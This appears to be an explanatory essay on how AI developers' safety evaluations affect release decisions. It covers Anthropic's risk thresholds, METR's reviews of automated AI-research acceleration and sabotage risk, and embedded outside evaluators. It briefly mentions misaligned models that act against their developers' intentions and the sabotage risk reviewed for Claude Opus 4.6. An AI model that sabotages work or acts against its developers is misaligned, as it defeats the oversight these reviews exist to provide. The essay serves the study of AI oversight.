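Companies also have reasons to exaggerate how much evaluations influence their decisions. A developer gains a reputation for caution by announcing that a test led it to add safeguards, but gains nothing by announcing that it ignored a warning. OpenAI described its testers' doubts only after it had withdrawn the update. There seems to be no published count of how often evaluations change release decisions, and one based on the companies' own announcements would have both biases.

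A company's decision can be easier to interpret when it goes against the company's commercial interests. Moonshot's lower score and Anthropic's lost sales are hard to explain without some concern about misuse. When a company releases a model after good test results, the results and the commercial motive favour the same choice, so the tests might have been decisive or the company might have released the model anyway.

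Decisions about development matter as well as decisions about release. In August 2026, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic had an internal model that appeared more powerful than Mythos and did not plan to release it. Anthropic had also raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models (ones that act against their developers' intentions) from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. It was not slowing its AI development in general.

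The timing alone doesn't show that Anthropic kept the model back because of the higher risk. A company may keep a model internal because it is expensive to run or because a better one is nearly ready. Staff can still use an unreleased model to build the next one, so not selling it removes only some of the risk.

OpenAI and Anthropic attribute the decisions above mainly to how models behaved in tests or with users, and none of them to an interpretability tool. Such tools have helped investigators in some auditing games. To show that one affected a release, the developer would have to report what the tool revealed, whether ordinary tests had missed it, and what changed in the model or the release plan as a result.

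### Thresholds fixed in advance

A developer can make a test's influence easier to trace by announcing beforehand which result would change its decision, and how. Suppose a company publishes a threshold, like the 4.8% chance of danger in the earlier release example. If the test result crosses that threshold and the company takes the costly step it promised, outsiders can compare its action with a commitment it made before it knew the result.

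Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy roughly required the company to determine, for each kind of threat, whether a model needed a particular level of safeguards. The company presented its tests as evidence that the model was above or below the threshold. Under the version adopted that month, Anthropic must still address whether a model has crossed certain thresholds, but the policy puts more emphasis on an overall judgement of risk.

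An overall judgement can take account of more evidence, and Anthropic may have had little choice but to make one. Mythos Preview did so well on many of the company's most objective tests that those tests could no longer measure its limits. Anthropic had to rely more on trends in performance, which it calls "highly noisy", and on reports from its own staff. But with an overall judgement, outsiders can't easily work out which finding would have led to a different conclusion.

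Developers can also change a threshold. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for the automation of AI research among the changes since the previous report. Such a change can be justified, for instance if the old definition no longer matched the danger. But a threshold that a company revises after learning how its models perform is weaker evidence than one it leaves unchanged.

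In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz expects developers to change or ignore a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. He also expects them to treat an obviously dangerous model as having crossed the threshold, even if it is technically below it. If he is right, the developer's own view of the danger affects the decision more than the published threshold does. Mowshowitz would still prefer companies to honour their thresholds even when they think a case shouldn't count, because a commitment is worth little if the company can make exceptions.

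### Whether Anthropic had met its research threshold

The threshold for automated research soon led to a disagreement. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the threshold has two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect its models to be improving at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that AI is the cause, rather than, say, a faster increase in computing power.

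In the public version of its August report, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2." METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, also read the private version. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered a figure above two plausible.

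METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed with Anthropic that the models available in July posed a low risk of catastrophe. It disagreed about whether the models had crossed the threshold, which METR describes as an early warning, and found it plausible that they had. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

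On the same day, METR published a separate study of the company's progress up to October, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The table gives the study's estimates as Brinsa reports them. A value of 1 would mean no acceleration.

| Basis of the estimate | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of benchmark scores | 1.9 (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
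| The same scores, with other assumptions about the difficulty of the tasks | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Judgement of most of the team, from all the evidence | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them |

These estimates are too imprecise to distinguish an acceleration of 1.9 from one of 2.1. The choice of comparison period adds to the uncertainty, since an unusually slow period before late 2025 would make later progress look faster. METR also estimated, very roughly, that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase by October. With such imprecise estimates and a result so close to the threshold, the company has to decide for itself whether to report a crossing.

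Anthropic changed its public position within days. Shortly before METR's publication, it had said in an investor filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the study, wrote on 6 November that Anthropic seemed to have crossed it already. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended filing that it had met the threshold. It said it based this on the progress it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

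The order of events suggests that METR's findings may have influenced Anthropic, but there are other explanations. The first filing shows the company already expected to meet the threshold soon. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the policy, said many of METR's conclusions matched his own. Anthropic had a separate reason to be cautious, because companies can face legal trouble for misleading investors.

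The new statement doesn't settle the disagreement about August either. The threshold covers expected progress as well as observed progress, so Anthropic could accept that it had met the threshold in November without accepting METR's reading of the earlier data. A company can also announce that it has met a threshold without changing what it trains or releases. To show an effect on those decisions, someone would have to identify a plan that Anthropic changed as a result.

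### Outside reviewers inside the companies

Reviewers can show more of a company's reasoning if they see its documents before the public does. In March, METR (2026) published reviews of two versions of Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would commit sabotage, dated 11 February and 3 March. METR expected Anthropic to update the public version to resemble the later one. Readers can compare the two reviews to see what changed, although the reviews by themselves don't show that METR caused the changes.

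In May, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's February risk report more severely, finding that the section on automated research did not give adequate evidence for its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how people used its models. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, because of its small sample, its framing and how hard people find it to estimate such effects. A company can respond to this kind of criticism by running a better survey, without reconsidering any release.

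The terms of such reviews affect how much readers can learn from them. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published in October, relied only on the risk report, and Anthropic could veto its publication. The company removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. But if Anthropic had vetoed the review, the public might never have known it existed.

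Anthropic announced different terms on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators*. Six METR staff would get access similar to employees', and Anthropic could require narrow redactions but could not veto their reports. In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with four groups, including METR and Apollo, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

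METR's study of Anthropic's research shows what evaluators can learn with closer access. Between 12 August and 29 October, METR interviewed researchers and saw test scores for unreleased models and internal measures of training. It could date each model from the day most employees got access to it. Someone who saw only public releases would have missed some models that were already helping to build their successors.

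Anthropic could decline individual requests during the study, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that the details could help other developers progress faster. METR was free to reveal that these redactions existed and mattered. Readers therefore know how much they are taking on trust, but they still can't check the conclusions. McCandlish acknowledged this problem. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wanted fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of getting the study at all, and suggested that Congress demand the full version.

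Reviewers with this kind of access could measure the effect of evaluations more directly than anyone has so far. A company could record its release plan, planned safeguards and reasons before the main test results arrive and update the record afterwards, as in the experiments where people decide before they see the AI's advice. The reviewers would keep both versions for every model, including those the company never releases, and publish how often the plan changed.

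A record of changes to release plans would miss some of the influence of testing. Staff learn a lot about a model during training, so the first plan would already reflect early results, as it did when Anthropic arranged its 24-hour review. Managers who know that reviewers are counting changes might also write a bold first plan so they can be seen to revise it. Reviewers could make this tactic harder by asking for the first plan before training starts and checking it against the company's budgets and launch preparations.
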